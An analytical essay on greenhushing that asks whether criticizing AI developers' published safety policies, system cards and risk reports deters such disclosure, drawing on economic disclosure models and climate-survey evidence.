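# Greenhushing and whether criticizing disclosers deters AI safety disclosure

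## What greenhushing is, and the question it raises about AI safety documents

Greenhushing is deliberately saying little or nothing about real environmental work or targets. The word plays on greenwashing, which means making environmental performance look better than it is. Suppose a paint manufacturer decides to halve its emissions by 2032. It hires engineers and reports progress to its board every quarter, but leaves the target out of its annual report, website and advertising. Nothing the company has published is false, and it may be doing everything a campaigner would ask of it. But nobody outside the company can check its progress, hold it to the date or copy what worked.

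Real examples of greenhushing are hard to find because a company that does it well leaves no public evidence. Outsiders can only notice when a company that used to talk about its environmental efforts stops. BlackRock and Vanguard, two very large investment firms, removed references to their climate goals from their websites, according to Grist's *Greenhushing, Explained*, possibly because of a Republican backlash against "woke investing". The World Economic Forum's *What is ‘greenhushing’ and is it really a cause for concern?* describes another company that labelled its products "green" and was promptly accused of greenwashing. Several months later, it parted with its head of sustainability and stopped talking about its environmental efforts altogether.

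Neither case is a clear example of greenhushing prompted by criticism of a company's claims. The investment firms faced political hostility to having climate goals at all, which is different from complaints that their claims were poor. And a company that loses its head of sustainability may have stopped doing sustainability work, not just talking about it, in which case it is not greenhushing. The definition of greenhushing covers only conduct, not motive. The claim that criticism motivates greenhushing is separate and has its own history.

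### From "greenmuting" to "greenhushing"

In *Inside the “greenmuting” paradox*, Joel Makower credits Greenpeace with coining "greenwashing" in the early 1990s, but the World Economic Forum dates the word to the 1980s. For years, mostly activists and corporate critics used it. Then in 2007 a Canadian firm, TerraChoice Environmental Marketing, sent researchers into six big-box stores to record every environmental claim they could find on a product. They found 1,753 claims on 1,018 products, and concluded that all but one of the products carried claims that were false or risked misleading the buyer.

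TerraChoice sorted the faults into "Six Sins of Greenwashing". Less than 1 percent of the claims were outright false. The most common fault, at 57 percent, was the "hidden tradeoff", which means presenting a product as green because of one attribute, such as the recycled content of paper, and leaving out the rest. Another 26 percent lacked any proof that a shopper could easily find. Makower doubted that all of this counted as greenwashing, which for him implies intent, and attributed much of it to sloppiness.

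Bob Langert, then vice president of sustainability at McDonald's, responded to the study on his corporate blog. He agreed that environmental marketing had its dangers, but thought many companies were reluctant to talk about their efforts because they expected only criticism. He called this silence "greenmuting" and listed six sins of his own to match TerraChoice's: fearing that campaign groups would "rip into" any company that made a claim, waiting for complete scientific certainty, assuming that few customers choose on environmental grounds, treating green consumers as a niche, worrying that talk would create pressure for unprofitable action, and staying out of any conversation about greenwashing.

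Langert offered an opinion without data, and he worked for a famous brand. Makower observes that such brands attract charges of greenwashing roughly in proportion to their size. Even so, Langert treated fear of critics as one reason among several, and he did not ask the critics to stop. He advised companies to follow TerraChoice's list and keep talking. Makower added that activists could keep their guard up but needed to "lighten up".

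The word "greenhushing" spread from 2022, when South Pole, a Swiss climate consultancy and developer of carbon offsets, reported that nearly a quarter of the companies it surveyed did not plan to publicize their emissions targets. Jason Jay, who directs the Sustainability Initiative at MIT's Sloan School of Management, told the World Economic Forum that the habit was an old one. In his account, a company's claim raises expectations, which bring scrutiny, and the scrutiny can turn into a hunt for failures. If outsiders respond to a goal by shouting that progress is too slow, the company has an incentive "to be a little quieter".

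Jay's account concerns a discloser, a company that publishes information it could have kept private. The disclosure penalty is the harm a discloser suffers because it published. The silence penalty is the harm a company may suffer because it did not publish, for instance when investors or journalists assume the worst.

### The AI documents

Developers of advanced AI systems also publish much about themselves that they could once have kept private. Three kinds of document matter here, and in each the developer writes about itself.

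A frontier safety policy contains a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and limiting severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. Developers typically also set out when they will run tests, how they will stop thieves from copying the model, and what safeguards they will place on its use. Eight of the twelve policies include conditions for halting development.

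Anthropic began the practice in September 2023 with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). No law required it, and the British government could only ask for such material when it prepared for its AI Safety Summit that autumn. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) uses the word "requested". In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish a policy, and four more joined later. METR counted only twelve policies in December 2025, so some of the twenty companies had not published one as promised. California has since required large developers to publish theirs, under Senate Bill 53.

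A system card is a document that a developer issues with a model to report how it tested the model and what the tests found, whereas a policy sets rules in advance. Anthropic issued one for Claude Opus 4, for example. Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, measured how much access to the model helped novices with biological tasks, how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a set of biology questions. System cards also began as a voluntary practice. The more thorough a company's tests are and the more frankly it reports them, the more a hostile reader can quote against it.

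A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much danger its models pose and why. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required these reports since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Each report must connect a model's abilities to the ways it might cause harm and to the protections in place, assess the overall risk, and give the company's reasoning on whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic publishes the reports with some redactions and aims to have outside experts review them. The company imposed the reporting requirement on itself and calls the policy "our voluntary framework".

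Critics can dispute more in these documents than in most climate disclosures. An emissions target specifies a quantity and a date, and there are established ways to count emissions, whereas a risk report is a multi-step argument about events that have not happened, and a reader can dispute any step.

### What a critic can object to

People who talk about "criticism of AI companies" often run together complaints that push companies in opposite directions. It helps to separate three kinds.

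- Criticism of content is criticism of what a published document says or reveals. Example: readers of the first RSP complained that Anthropic had not specified the conditions under which it would stop building more powerful models.
- Criticism of absence is criticism of a company for publishing nothing, or publishing late. Example: in late 2023 critics could fault OpenAI because it had not yet released a counterpart to the RSP.
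- Criticism of a broken commitment is criticism of a company for missing or weakening something it had said it would do. Example: critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word in February 2026, when it revised a policy that had contained, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe it, a commitment to pause.

Criticism of what a company discloses can fall only on companies that disclose, so it adds to the disclosure penalty. Criticism of a company for not disclosing adds to the silence penalty. Criticism of a broken commitment usually requires an earlier public promise. A company can avoid it by keeping its promise or by promising nothing, but only promising nothing deprives the public of information.

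Criticism of a gap in a published document counts as criticism of content, because readers can find the gap only once the document exists. In 2023 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, scored the companies' replies to the British request and gave Anthropic 82 percent. Anthropic lost points mainly for saying too little about how it collects and audits its training data. The centre also complained that Anthropic had spread its replies over several web pages, a criticism it could not have made of a company that ignored the request. But disclosure also helped Anthropic, which received particular credit on responsible scaling as the only company that had published a policy by then.

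### The worry in AI debate

The idea that AI developers are penalized for speaking up appeared soon after the first RSP. On 31 October 2023, the day before the British summit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards the risk from advanced AI as unacceptably high, published a review of the government's requests to AI companies and the companies' responses. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) gave every company an F, though some "a much higher F grade than others".

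The post also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers argue in public. A critic of the RSP replied there before OpenAI had published its policy. The commenter spent most of the reply warning people not to think the RSP more concrete than it was, and complaining that others had oversold it as a set of firm conditions for stopping. But near the end, the commenter conceded that Anthropic was getting "a disproportionate amount of criticism because they're the ones who spoke up", while the other developers had no scaling policies at all.

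The remark is weak evidence. It records one person's impression, with no count of who had criticized whom, and "disproportionate" could mean out of proportion to the quality of the policy, to the danger the company poses, or to the criticism its rivals received. It carries some weight as an admission because the commenter had no wish to shield Anthropic. The commenter did not predict that Anthropic would publish less as a result, and saw no reason to hold back criticism. In the same reply, the commenter concluded that the whole approach of scaling policies seemed insufficient.

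A later forum exchange came closer to a claim about deterrence. One participant could see no reason for Anthropic to publish so few details of its internal procedure for reporting breaches of the RSP, unless the details would look weak. An Anthropic employee answered that preparing internal documents for release takes a lot of time, and that someone might seize on a misreading and jump to conclusions. The participant mostly withdrew the suspicion, conceding that companies get too little credit for sharing good policies and that "it's often correct to not share". In another reply, someone argued that the worst likely outcome was a few people saying mean things, which seemed minor.

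That is typical of the disagreement. Both sides accept that a published document will attract some unfair readings, but they differ on whether those readings do enough harm to change what a company does. The employee mentioned staff time as well as hostile readers, so the answer does not settle the question.

### The deterrence claim in three parts

The deterrence claim is the claim that criticizing what companies disclose causes them, or others watching, to disclose less. People who use it as a reason for gentler criticism are relying on three statements:

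1. Disclosers draw more criticism than silent companies.
2. Companies respond by saying less.
3. The information lost outweighs what the criticism gains.

Each can be true or false whatever the truth of the others, and the sections that follow test them.

To find out whether disclosers draw more criticism, we have to count all the criticism, including criticism of companies for not publishing. In October 2023 Anthropic had the only published scaling policy, so every objection to the wording of a scaling policy was about Anthropic's. Counting only those objections would tell us little about how critics treated the companies overall. Company size also confuses the comparison. If large, well-known companies both publish more and attract more critics, disclosers will seem to be criticized for publishing even when publishing has drawn no extra criticism.

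Even if the imbalance is real, companies may keep publishing because customers, staff or governments want the documents. Anthropic, for example, lists eight further versions of the RSP between October 2024 and July 2026. But the number of versions is a poor measure of what a company tells the public, because a developer can publish as often as before and promise less each time. The deterrent effect, if there is one, may also fall on a competitor that saw how the RSP was received and decided not to write its own. Conversely, executives may keep quiet because they expect to be attacked, even if silent companies suffer just as much.

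Whether the loss outweighs the gain is partly a value judgement. Grist points out that when companies go quiet, outsiders find it harder to scrutinize them and other companies find it harder to learn from their mistakes. But some silence is an improvement. Austin Whitman, who ran Climate Neutral, a nonprofit that certifies climate pledges, wanted far more disclosure and thought companies needed to feel that it would not backfire on them. He also thought that companies which had been spreading misleading claims about their climate progress "should shut up about it". In the AI case, the criticism itself was informative. People who had heard that the first RSP firmly committed Anthropic to stop under stated conditions learned from its critics that the text committed the company to less. Any assessment has to weigh such corrections against the documents that a developer might have published but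 did not, which are much harder to observe.

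## How to work out whether a company gains by staying silent

Criticism can deter disclosure only if a company is better off keeping quiet. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when silence is the better choice, mostly for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. They first concluded that a seller gains nothing by staying silent.

### Why silence ought to fail

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a single seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may be as vague about it as they like, but may not lie. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer assumes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, buyers take "at least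 six" to mean exactly six. Buyers always assume the lowest number that fits the label, so the seller does best to give the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can show or hide each of several pieces of data about a product. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by hiding nothing that matters to the purchase.

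With many companies, the argument works from the top down. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose that only students above 3.8 disclose their grades. The rest average 2.9, so an employer will assume that anyone who stays silent has a 2.9, and every student between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by disclosing. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 gain by disclosing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain from disclosing.

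If climate disclosure worked this way, greenhushing could not last. Investors would assume that a manufacturer with no published emissions target had no target, so any manufacturer that had one would publish it. But the argument holds only under strong conditions. Statements have to be true, cheap to make and easy to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical school to follow. Observers also have to know that the company is holding something back. Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

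### Two ways the argument breaks down

Disclosure may be costly. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Smith's slides set out, every company that discloses pays a fixed cost. A company then discloses only if its value is above some threshold. At the threshold, a company does equally well either way, because its value minus the cost equals the average value of the silent companies. If revealing a grade average is as bad for a student as losing 0.3 grade points, the threshold is 2.6, because the silent students then average 2.3, which is also what a student with a 2.6 has left after the loss. Doubling the loss raises the threshold to 3.2, and at a loss of 1.0 nobody discloses.

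Harsh criticism of every discloser alike would act as a cost of this kind. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) restates the finding that the threshold rises with the cost. It also restates a later finding that the threshold falls when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information harms a company more. By that reasoning, a developer loses less by withholding a risk report than a manufacturer loses by withholding its emissions figures, which are more precise.

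The argument also fails if observers cannot tell whether there was anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One answer is that a manager may have no information and no way to prove it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no information. If a fifth of the students in Smith's example had no grades yet, employers would assume an average of about 2.62 for anyone silent, and every student with a lower average would keep quiet. If only one student in twenty had no grades, the threshold would drop to about 2.37.

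Both models explain why companies stay silent, but neither fully explains greenhushing, where companies with a lot to show sometimes say less than companies with little. In both models, the silent companies are worse than the ones that disclose. If disclosing costs enough, good companies stay silent too, but only if all the worse ones do.

Harbaugh and To (2005) offer one explanation for staying silent about good news. If mediocre people can have the same good news, those who need it most will be the most eager to announce it, so announcing it can make someone look mediocre. A person others already expect to be good may therefore keep quiet. Harbaugh and To tested the idea by looking at which university teachers used "Dr" or "Professor" in their voicemail greetings and course syllabi.

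### A model in which trusted companies disclose less

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different route, in which outsiders scrutinize what a company discloses and sometimes judge a good company unfairly. Some companies in the model have strong sustainability governance, meaning that they manage their environmental and social risks well, and the others are weak. Investors cannot see which is which, but they can count a company's sustainability initiatives. The model has these parts:

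- x is the investors' belief, before any scrutiny, that the company is good. It rises with the number of initiatives.
- d is the level of disclosure a good company chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that outsiders scrutinize the company.
- a is the chance that a good company passes scrutiny.
- f is the factor by which a weak company's chance is lower, so a weak company passes with chance a·f.

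The last two assumptions are that disclosure costs d²/2, so each extra step costs more than the one before, and that weak companies copy whatever level the good companies choose, because any other level would reveal that they are weak.

Treating d as the chance of scrutiny is crude, but it has some support from people who study reporting. Mirko Heinle, an accounting professor at Wharton, told Knowledge at Wharton about the same worry, that outsiders scrutinize the companies that report things.

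A good company wants investors to believe that it is good. To find its best level of disclosure, start with the chance that a company passes scrutiny when nobody knows its type. That is a·x + a·f·(1−x), or a·m for short, where

m = x + f(1−x).

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the investors' belief after each result:

after a pass: x / m

after a failure: (1−a)·x / (1−a·m)

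A good company passes with chance a and fails with chance 1−a, so on average scrutiny leaves investors with a belief of

a·x / m + (1−a)²·x / (1−a·m).

Without scrutiny their belief stays at x. Subtracting x gives the average gain from scrutiny, G. Putting everything over the common denominator m(1−a·m) reduces the top line to a·x·(1−m)², and 1−m equals (1−x)(1−f), so

G = a·x·(1−x)²·(1−f)² / [m(1−a·m)].

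The company's total payoff is x + d·G − d²/2. A small increase in disclosure, d, adds G per unit and subtracts d per unit, so the payoff is highest when d equals G.

If a = 0.8 and f = 0.5, a good company passes four times in five and a weak one twice in five. G is then about 0.053 for a company that investors think is probably weak (x = 0.1), about 0.095 at x = 0.35, which is close to its peak, and only about 0.025 at x = 0.8. The most trusted of the three companies therefore discloses least. The paper looks for this pattern in data on 1,512 listed companies. The comparison between the values of G is more informative than their sizes, which depend on the arbitrary cost d²/2.

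The paper explains the fall by saying that a company with a long record has little to gain from disclosing more, and that the expected loss from a bad verdict outweighs the gain. The formula supports the first claim but not the second. At x = 0.35, a good company's chance of passing adds an average of 0.135 to the investors' belief, and its chance of failing subtracts an average of 0.040. At x = 0.8, the figures are 0.071 and 0.046. The expected loss hardly changes, but the expected gain nearly halves because investors who already trust a company cannot come to trust it much more. This explains why a trusted company would say less. But the gain is still larger than the loss, and G is above zero whenever x is between 0 and 1. A good company in this model therefore always benefits from scrutiny on average and always discloses something, so the model cannot explain why a company would say nothing.

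### Adding a penalty for publishing and a penalty for silence

In the model, criticism can hurt a company only by making investors think it is weak. In practice, a hostile story may also take up weeks of staff time, lose the company a contract or lead to a lawsuit, even if nobody changes their mind about how well the company manages its risks. Silence can also hurt a company, for example if a customer refuses to buy without seeing test results.

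The following extension, which is not in the paper, adds both. Let c be the extra harm to a company that fails scrutiny, on top of the damage to its reputation. Let s be the silence penalty, which a company bears in full if it discloses nothing and escapes in proportion to how much it discloses. Both are in the same units as the investors' belief, so c = 0.2 is as bad for the company as a fall of 20 percentage points in that belief. A good company fails with chance 1−a, so each unit of disclosure now costs it an extra (1−a)·c on average and saves it s. The best level of disclosure becomes

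G − (1−a)·c + s,

or zero if that comes out negative.

| Belief that the company is good (x) | No penalties | c = 0.2 | c = 0.2 and s = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.043 |
| 0.35 | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.085 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.015 |

With c = 0.2 and a = 0.8, the expected penalty is 0.04. The trusted company at x = 0.8 could gain less than that from scrutiny, so it goes silent, while the company at x = 0.35 still discloses. A silence penalty of 0.03 is enough to make the trusted company disclose again.

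Whether companies go quiet depends on the gap between the expected penalty for publishing and the penalty for silence, so a critic cannot predict it from the harshness of the criticism alone. If critics become twice as harsh, raising c to 0.4, and the silence penalty rises from 0.03 to 0.07, every company in the table discloses exactly as much as before. But even mild criticism can silence a trusted company if there is no penalty for silence. At x = 0.8, any c above about 0.13 is enough.

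Disclosure also depends on how often critics wrongly fail good companies. If a good company passes 95 percent of the time instead of 80 percent, and the penalty for failing, c, stays at 0.2, its expected penalty falls from 0.04 to 0.01. G at x = 0.8 rises from 0.025 to 0.058 because a pass is now better evidence that a company is good. The trusted company therefore goes from silence to a disclosure level of 0.048.

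The extension also changes which companies stay silent. At c = 0.3, the companies at x = 0.1 and x = 0.8 are both silent, and only the one in the middle discloses. This may help explain a finding that does not fit the original model. *An investigation of how and why organizations enact greenhushing* (2025) compares the online content of 300 hotels with their sustainability ratings and reports widespread greenhushing, especially among the less sustainable hotels. Interviews with 16 marketers in service businesses pointed to fear of greenwashing accusations and a lack of confidence in their own practices. A company that doubts its own practices expects to fail scrutiny more often, so any given penalty matters more to its decision. But the finding matches the extension only loosely, because a hotel's rating can differ from what its customers believe about it.

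### Whether the assumptions hold for AI developers

The model was built for stock-market investors judging large numbers of companies. Only a dozen or so developers publish frontier safety policies, and critics know each of them by name. The arithmetic still works, because x can stand for what observers believe about one company instead of a share of many. But the small number of developers weakens the link between disclosure and scrutiny. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which compares what companies disclose about their models, covers 13 companies, including some that publish little about risk, so a developer of that size cannot escape attention by keeping quiet.

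If outsiders have an even chance of scrutinizing a developer's conduct however little it publishes, silence avoids only half of the scrutiny. The gain from passing and the penalty for failing then count half as much in the developer's decision, while the silence penalty still counts in full. For the company at x = 0.8 with c = 0.2, a silence penalty of about 0.007 is now enough to prevent complete silence, down from about 0.015.

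This holds only for criticism of what a company does. Only companies that disclose can be criticized for what their disclosures say, and in a small field they stand out. According to the index, only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluate risks before releasing a model and report the results on release. Heinle thought that companies fear standing out, and that common reporting standards would help because companies would all publish much the same thing.

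Many readers of these documents are experts, which should make it harder for a company to stay silent. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, modelled investors who sometimes find out whether a company has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the lower the threshold at which the company discloses. Readers of system cards often know that a developer has information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that companies already produce, for internal use, much of the information that new transparency rules would require them to disclose. A large developer therefore cannot easily pass for a company with nothing to report, or justify its silence by the cost of producing the information. Smith similarly argues that, in companies generally, when managers clearly have the information, costs of disclosure explain silence better than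 ignorance does.

But a reader may be sure that a company tested a model for biological risks and not know that one of the tests went badly. Milgrom's paper covers this situation with a version of the sales encounter in which the buyer can take in only some of the available data, so the salesman reports the most favourable items and leaves out the rest. A system card of several hundred pages could be selective in the same way, and only a specialist would notice what was missing.

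The audience's expertise also affects how often a good company passes. A specialist can tell a frank report of a bad result from evidence of carelessness, but other audiences may not be able to. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper that proposes a format for system cards, warns of legal and reputational trouble if readers take documented risks as a sign of negligence or unreliability. A good company is less likely to pass with those readers, so a developer could reasonably welcome scrutiny by specialists and still fear press coverage.

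The assumption that weak companies copy good ones fits AI developers badly. If they all copied, they would all disclose about the same amount. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policies of 12 developers on how openly they commit to sharing test results, and the scores range from 0 to 77 percent. Anthropic has the highest score, followed by OpenAI with 64 percent, and Google DeepMind has 43 percent. Copying seems more common where it is easy. Any company can write a taxonomy of risks, which lists the kinds of harm it considers, but only a company with good test results can publish them. In the transparency index, nine of the 13 companies publish a taxonomy, and four report risk results at release.

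Where developers differ this much, observers could in principle learn something from how much each one publishes, and the argument for unravelling would regain some force. They would have to be careful, because the scores measure what companies promise to share, not how safe their models are, and a developer with sound practices might publish little for fear of lawsuits or competitors.

Whether a company gains by staying silent then depends on whether observers treat silence as bad news. The 2026 model assumes that they do not. If nobody scrutinizes a company, investors in the model keep believing x, however little the company has published. That would be a poor assumption for AI capabilities. Companies publish capability results because investors, the media and customers use them to choose between models, and a developer that published none would look as if it had fallen behind. Publishing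 risk results brings no such benefit, and the transparency index suggests that it could even increase a company's liability and lead to lawsuits from customers harmed by those risks. This difference would explain why the same companies are so much more open about capabilities than about risks, although the index does not test that explanation.

Companies can also usually give an innocent explanation for silence, and one is enough to stop people from inferring that the company is hiding something unfavorable. The forum participant who suspected Anthropic of leaving out details that would look weak mostly dropped the suspicion once an employee offered one. An extremely skeptical reader would have assumed the worst anyway. Outsiders have no easy way to check such explanations. All 12 developers in the evaluation of safety frameworks scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their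 reports independently and without suppression, so nobody can confirm that a company has reported everything it knows.

Staying silent can still hurt a company. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, which the standard models cannot explain, and suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear being sued for keeping quiet. Those models cover only a single decision by a manager who cares only about today's share price. AI developers publish again with every major AI model, to much the same readers, who may believe a developer's good results if it has been frank about bad ones before.

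## How to read the evidence that climate criticism made companies go quiet

In theory, criticism can increase or decrease disclosure, so only evidence about real companies can show what it usually does. For climate disclosure, that evidence has to show both whether companies with real environmental work went quiet and whether critics caused it, which people often treat as one question.

### What South Pole's percentages measure

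Much of the press coverage of greenhushing is based on two surveys by South Pole. For the earlier one, the research firm Sapio questioned 1,220 organisations in August 2022. Nearly all had more than 1,000 employees, and every respondent made decisions about corporate social responsibility. Sapio asked about "science-based targets", which are emissions targets in line with what climate scientists consider necessary to limit warming.

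South Pole's *Net Zero and Beyond* (2022) states that 23 percent of all respondents had set a science-based target and did not plan to publicize it. The press release for the same survey, *Going green, then going dark* (2022), in one place describes the figure as a share of companies with science-based targets. Because only 72 percent of respondents had such a target, the first description means that 32 percent of those with a target did not plan to publicize it, while the second means that only about 17 percent of all respondents had a target they did not plan to publicize.

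Judging by the regional figures, about one company in six is a better guess than one in four. Among companies with targets, those in Belgium (41 percent) and the German-speaking countries (34 percent) were the most likely to keep them quiet, and those in Singapore (16 percent) were the least likely. The survey covered twelve regions in roughly equal numbers, so the overall figure could be 32 percent only if almost all the other regions were just below 34 percent.

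A company can also publish a target without publicizing it. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks these targets, requires companies to list them on its public website and disclose their emissions every year. South Pole explained in a note to editors that the quiet companies were simply not promoting their goals. Outsiders could still look up a listed target and hold the company to it, which they couldn't do if only the board had seen it.

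But some of the targets may never have been on the list. South Pole relied on what companies said about themselves, and 82 percent of respondents from oil and gas claimed to have a science-based target even though the initiative was refusing most companies in that industry, so some respondents were evidently using the term loosely. An unchecked target may be hidden from the public, but it is weaker evidence that the company is doing anything.

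The later survey covered 1,400 companies in 2023, and South Pole published the results in *Destination Zero* (2024). Communicating climate targets had become harder for 44 percent of respondents, and 58 percent of those were reducing their external communications as a result, or 26 percent of everyone surveyed. But the press release, South Pole's *Survey finds that most companies across nearly all sectors are going quiet* (2024), applies the 58 percent to companies that found communication "as or more difficult than before". Another 24 percent had found it about as difficult as they expected, so if they are included, the share would be about 39 percent of everyone surveyed. Elsewhere *Destination Zero* refers to "the 58% of surveyed companies", as if the figure applied to all respondents.

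The report gives the figure of 70 percent both for publicly listed companies and for companies that aim to reach net zero emissions by 2030. Listed companies made up 64 percent of the sample, so if 70 percent of them were cutting back, they alone would be 45 percent of everyone surveyed. That is more than the 26 or 39 percent that the other descriptions allow for the whole sample. The most likely explanation is that the 70 percent also covers only companies that found communication harder. The report drops that condition in at least one other place, where it gives 86 percent both as the share of food and drink companies that are communicating less and as the share among only those "who find climate communications challenging".

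| Figure | What the companies said | Possible share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (2022) | They have a science-based target and do not plan to publicize it | 17% or 23% |
| 58% (2023) | They are reducing climate communications | 26%, 39% or 58% |
| 70% (2023) | They are reducing climate communications (listed companies, or those with 2030 targets) | Unclear; 45% from listed companies alone if taken literally |
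| 18% (2023) | They do not plan to publicize their science-based targets at all | 18% at most |

Press accounts made the numbers even less clear. Grist reported that 70 percent of "sustainability-minded companies around the world" were deliberately hiding their climate goals. But the figure covered only some of those companies, and it measured reduced communication rather than hidden goals. A company can cut its climate press releases from ten a year to four without hiding its goals.

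The surveys also give little reason to think that silence was spreading. The only question that looks similar in both is whether companies planned to publicize their science-based targets. The share with no plans to do so fell from 23 to 18 percent, though the decline may not be real because the wording and the sample changed. But *Destination Zero* called greenhushing "the new normal" in the same year.

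BusinessGreen's *'Greenhushing'* reports a similar figure from a survey for the environmental charity Earthwatch, in which nearly a quarter of medium and large British businesses admitted that they had under-communicated their sustainability practices in the past year. This is some independent evidence that companies hold back. But the two figures do not confirm each other, because under-communicating is not the same as having an unpublicized science-based target.

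### What counts as going quiet

South Pole develops and sells carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their emissions and often cite when claiming to be "carbon neutral". It therefore has a commercial interest in companies feeling free to make such claims. This interest may affect which survey answers South Pole finds alarming, though it doesn't make the answers false.

NewClimate Institute, a research organisation that assesses corporate climate pledges, read more than 70 corporate climate strategies from 2022 onwards and found no sign of greenhushing, but it did find companies withdrawing claims they could not support. Nestlé, Danone, Nike, Stellantis and Volvo Group were stepping back from claims of carbon neutrality that relied on offsets. Danone stopped calling brands such as Evian carbon neutral and made a more specific pledge, to cut methane emissions from fresh milk by 30 percent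 by 2030. NewClimate Institute also objected that South Pole had not checked the companies' answers and that greenhushing had no agreed definition.

NewClimate Institute counted only retreats from transparent, well-supported communication as greenhushing, so dropping an unsupported claim could not count. In South Pole's survey, the same decision could count, because the company was deliberately saying less. Both organisations could be describing Danone accurately. For anyone worried about lost information, NewClimate Institute's definition is more useful, since the public loses little when a company stops making a claim it could not justify.

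NewClimate Institute (2024) found no greenhushing, but it studied only some of the world's largest companies. It reviewed 20 in depth and updated its assessments of 31 others, and the 51 had combined revenues of $6.1 trillion. Companies that large may have little choice about discussing their climate plans. Jason Jay of MIT told the World Economic Forum that about 160 large companies are thought to cause 80 percent of global emissions and that all of them are under heavy scrutiny. A review of published strategies also cannot detect a smaller company that set a target and never announced it.

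A company that says little about its climate work may be doing good work or very little. Planet Tracker's *Greenhushing* warns investors that a company may stay vague to make them overestimate its performance. South Pole's respondents may also not have been doing as well as they claimed. In the later survey, 81 percent of companies said they were on track for net zero, and most of those with a target had set a date of 2030 or earlier, but South Pole doubted that these dates were realistic. A quiet company that is failing to cut its emissions does not meet the definition of greenhushing, and surveying its managers is a poor way to find out whether it is failing.

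### Comparing what companies do with what they publish

Other researchers have tried not to rely on companies' descriptions of themselves. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat*, which contains the model in which trusted companies disclose less, tests that model on 1,512 listed companies from 2003 to 2022. It gives each company two scores from 0 to 1 for each year. The internal score comes from 21 yes-or-no questions about what the company does, such as whether it uses environmental criteria to choose suppliers. The external score comes from 24 questions about what the company tells the public, such as whether it has reported its efforts to cut greenhouse gases or endorsed the UN Global Compact.

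In the simplest comparison in the data, disclosure rose at every step across ten bands of internal work. Companies in the highest band had external scores 0.43 above those in the lowest, which is equivalent to about ten more "yes" answers out of 24. The paper reports an inverted U, in which disclosure rises with internal work up to a point and then falls. That pattern appears in the band comparison only after a control for how much the company disclosed the year before. The table gives two versions of the result, one with that control and one without. Both allow for lasting differences between companies.

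| Band of internal work | Disclosure relative to the lowest band | The same, allowing for last year's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.052 | 0.020 |
| 5th | 0.211 | 0.051 |
| 8th | 0.245 | 0.040 |
| 10th (highest) | 0.253 | 0.023 |

The right-hand column compares companies that had disclosed equal amounts the year before. Companies in the highest band disclosed 0.028 less than those in the fifth band, a gap of about two-thirds of one question out of 24. In the paper's other versions with this control, the gap is about a quarter of a question. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with reputation, because a company that already answers "yes" to nearly everything has almost no room to disclose more.

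*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* fits a curve to the data, and in the basic version the curve peaks at an internal score of about 0.80. Three-quarters of the observations have scores of 0.58 or lower, so few companies are beyond the peak. The curve's formula also allows only one bend, so once disclosure levels off, the curve tends to turn downwards even if companies' actual disclosure does not. The data therefore give good evidence that disclosure levels off among the most active companies, but weak evidence that it falls.

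The paper also uses a controversy score for each company, based on 23 topics, that runs from 0 for a company involved in all of them to 100 for a company involved in none. After allowing for size and other differences, companies with no controversies had external scores about 0.026 lower than a company involved in all 23 would have. The paper's explanation is that trusted companies were protecting their reputations. But if public controversy silenced companies, the more controversial ones should have disclosed less, and they disclosed slightly more. The relationship disappears when each company is compared with itself over time, though controversy scores change so little from year to year that this test could miss a real effect. The scores also measure controversy over what companies did, not criticism of what they published.

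*Strategic silence* (Carlos and Lewis, 2018) studied companies that had earned a certification and did not mention it. Unlike the surveys, this design establishes that the companies had something to announce, because an outside body had certified them. As *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* summarizes the explanation, companies with strong reputations fear looking like hypocrites if another part of their business contradicts the claim. This is close to the claim that criticism deters disclosure, but a company can fear an accusation of hypocrisy before anyone has made one. The public also loses less information than it would from a missing emissions report, because the certifier may publish the names of certified companies.

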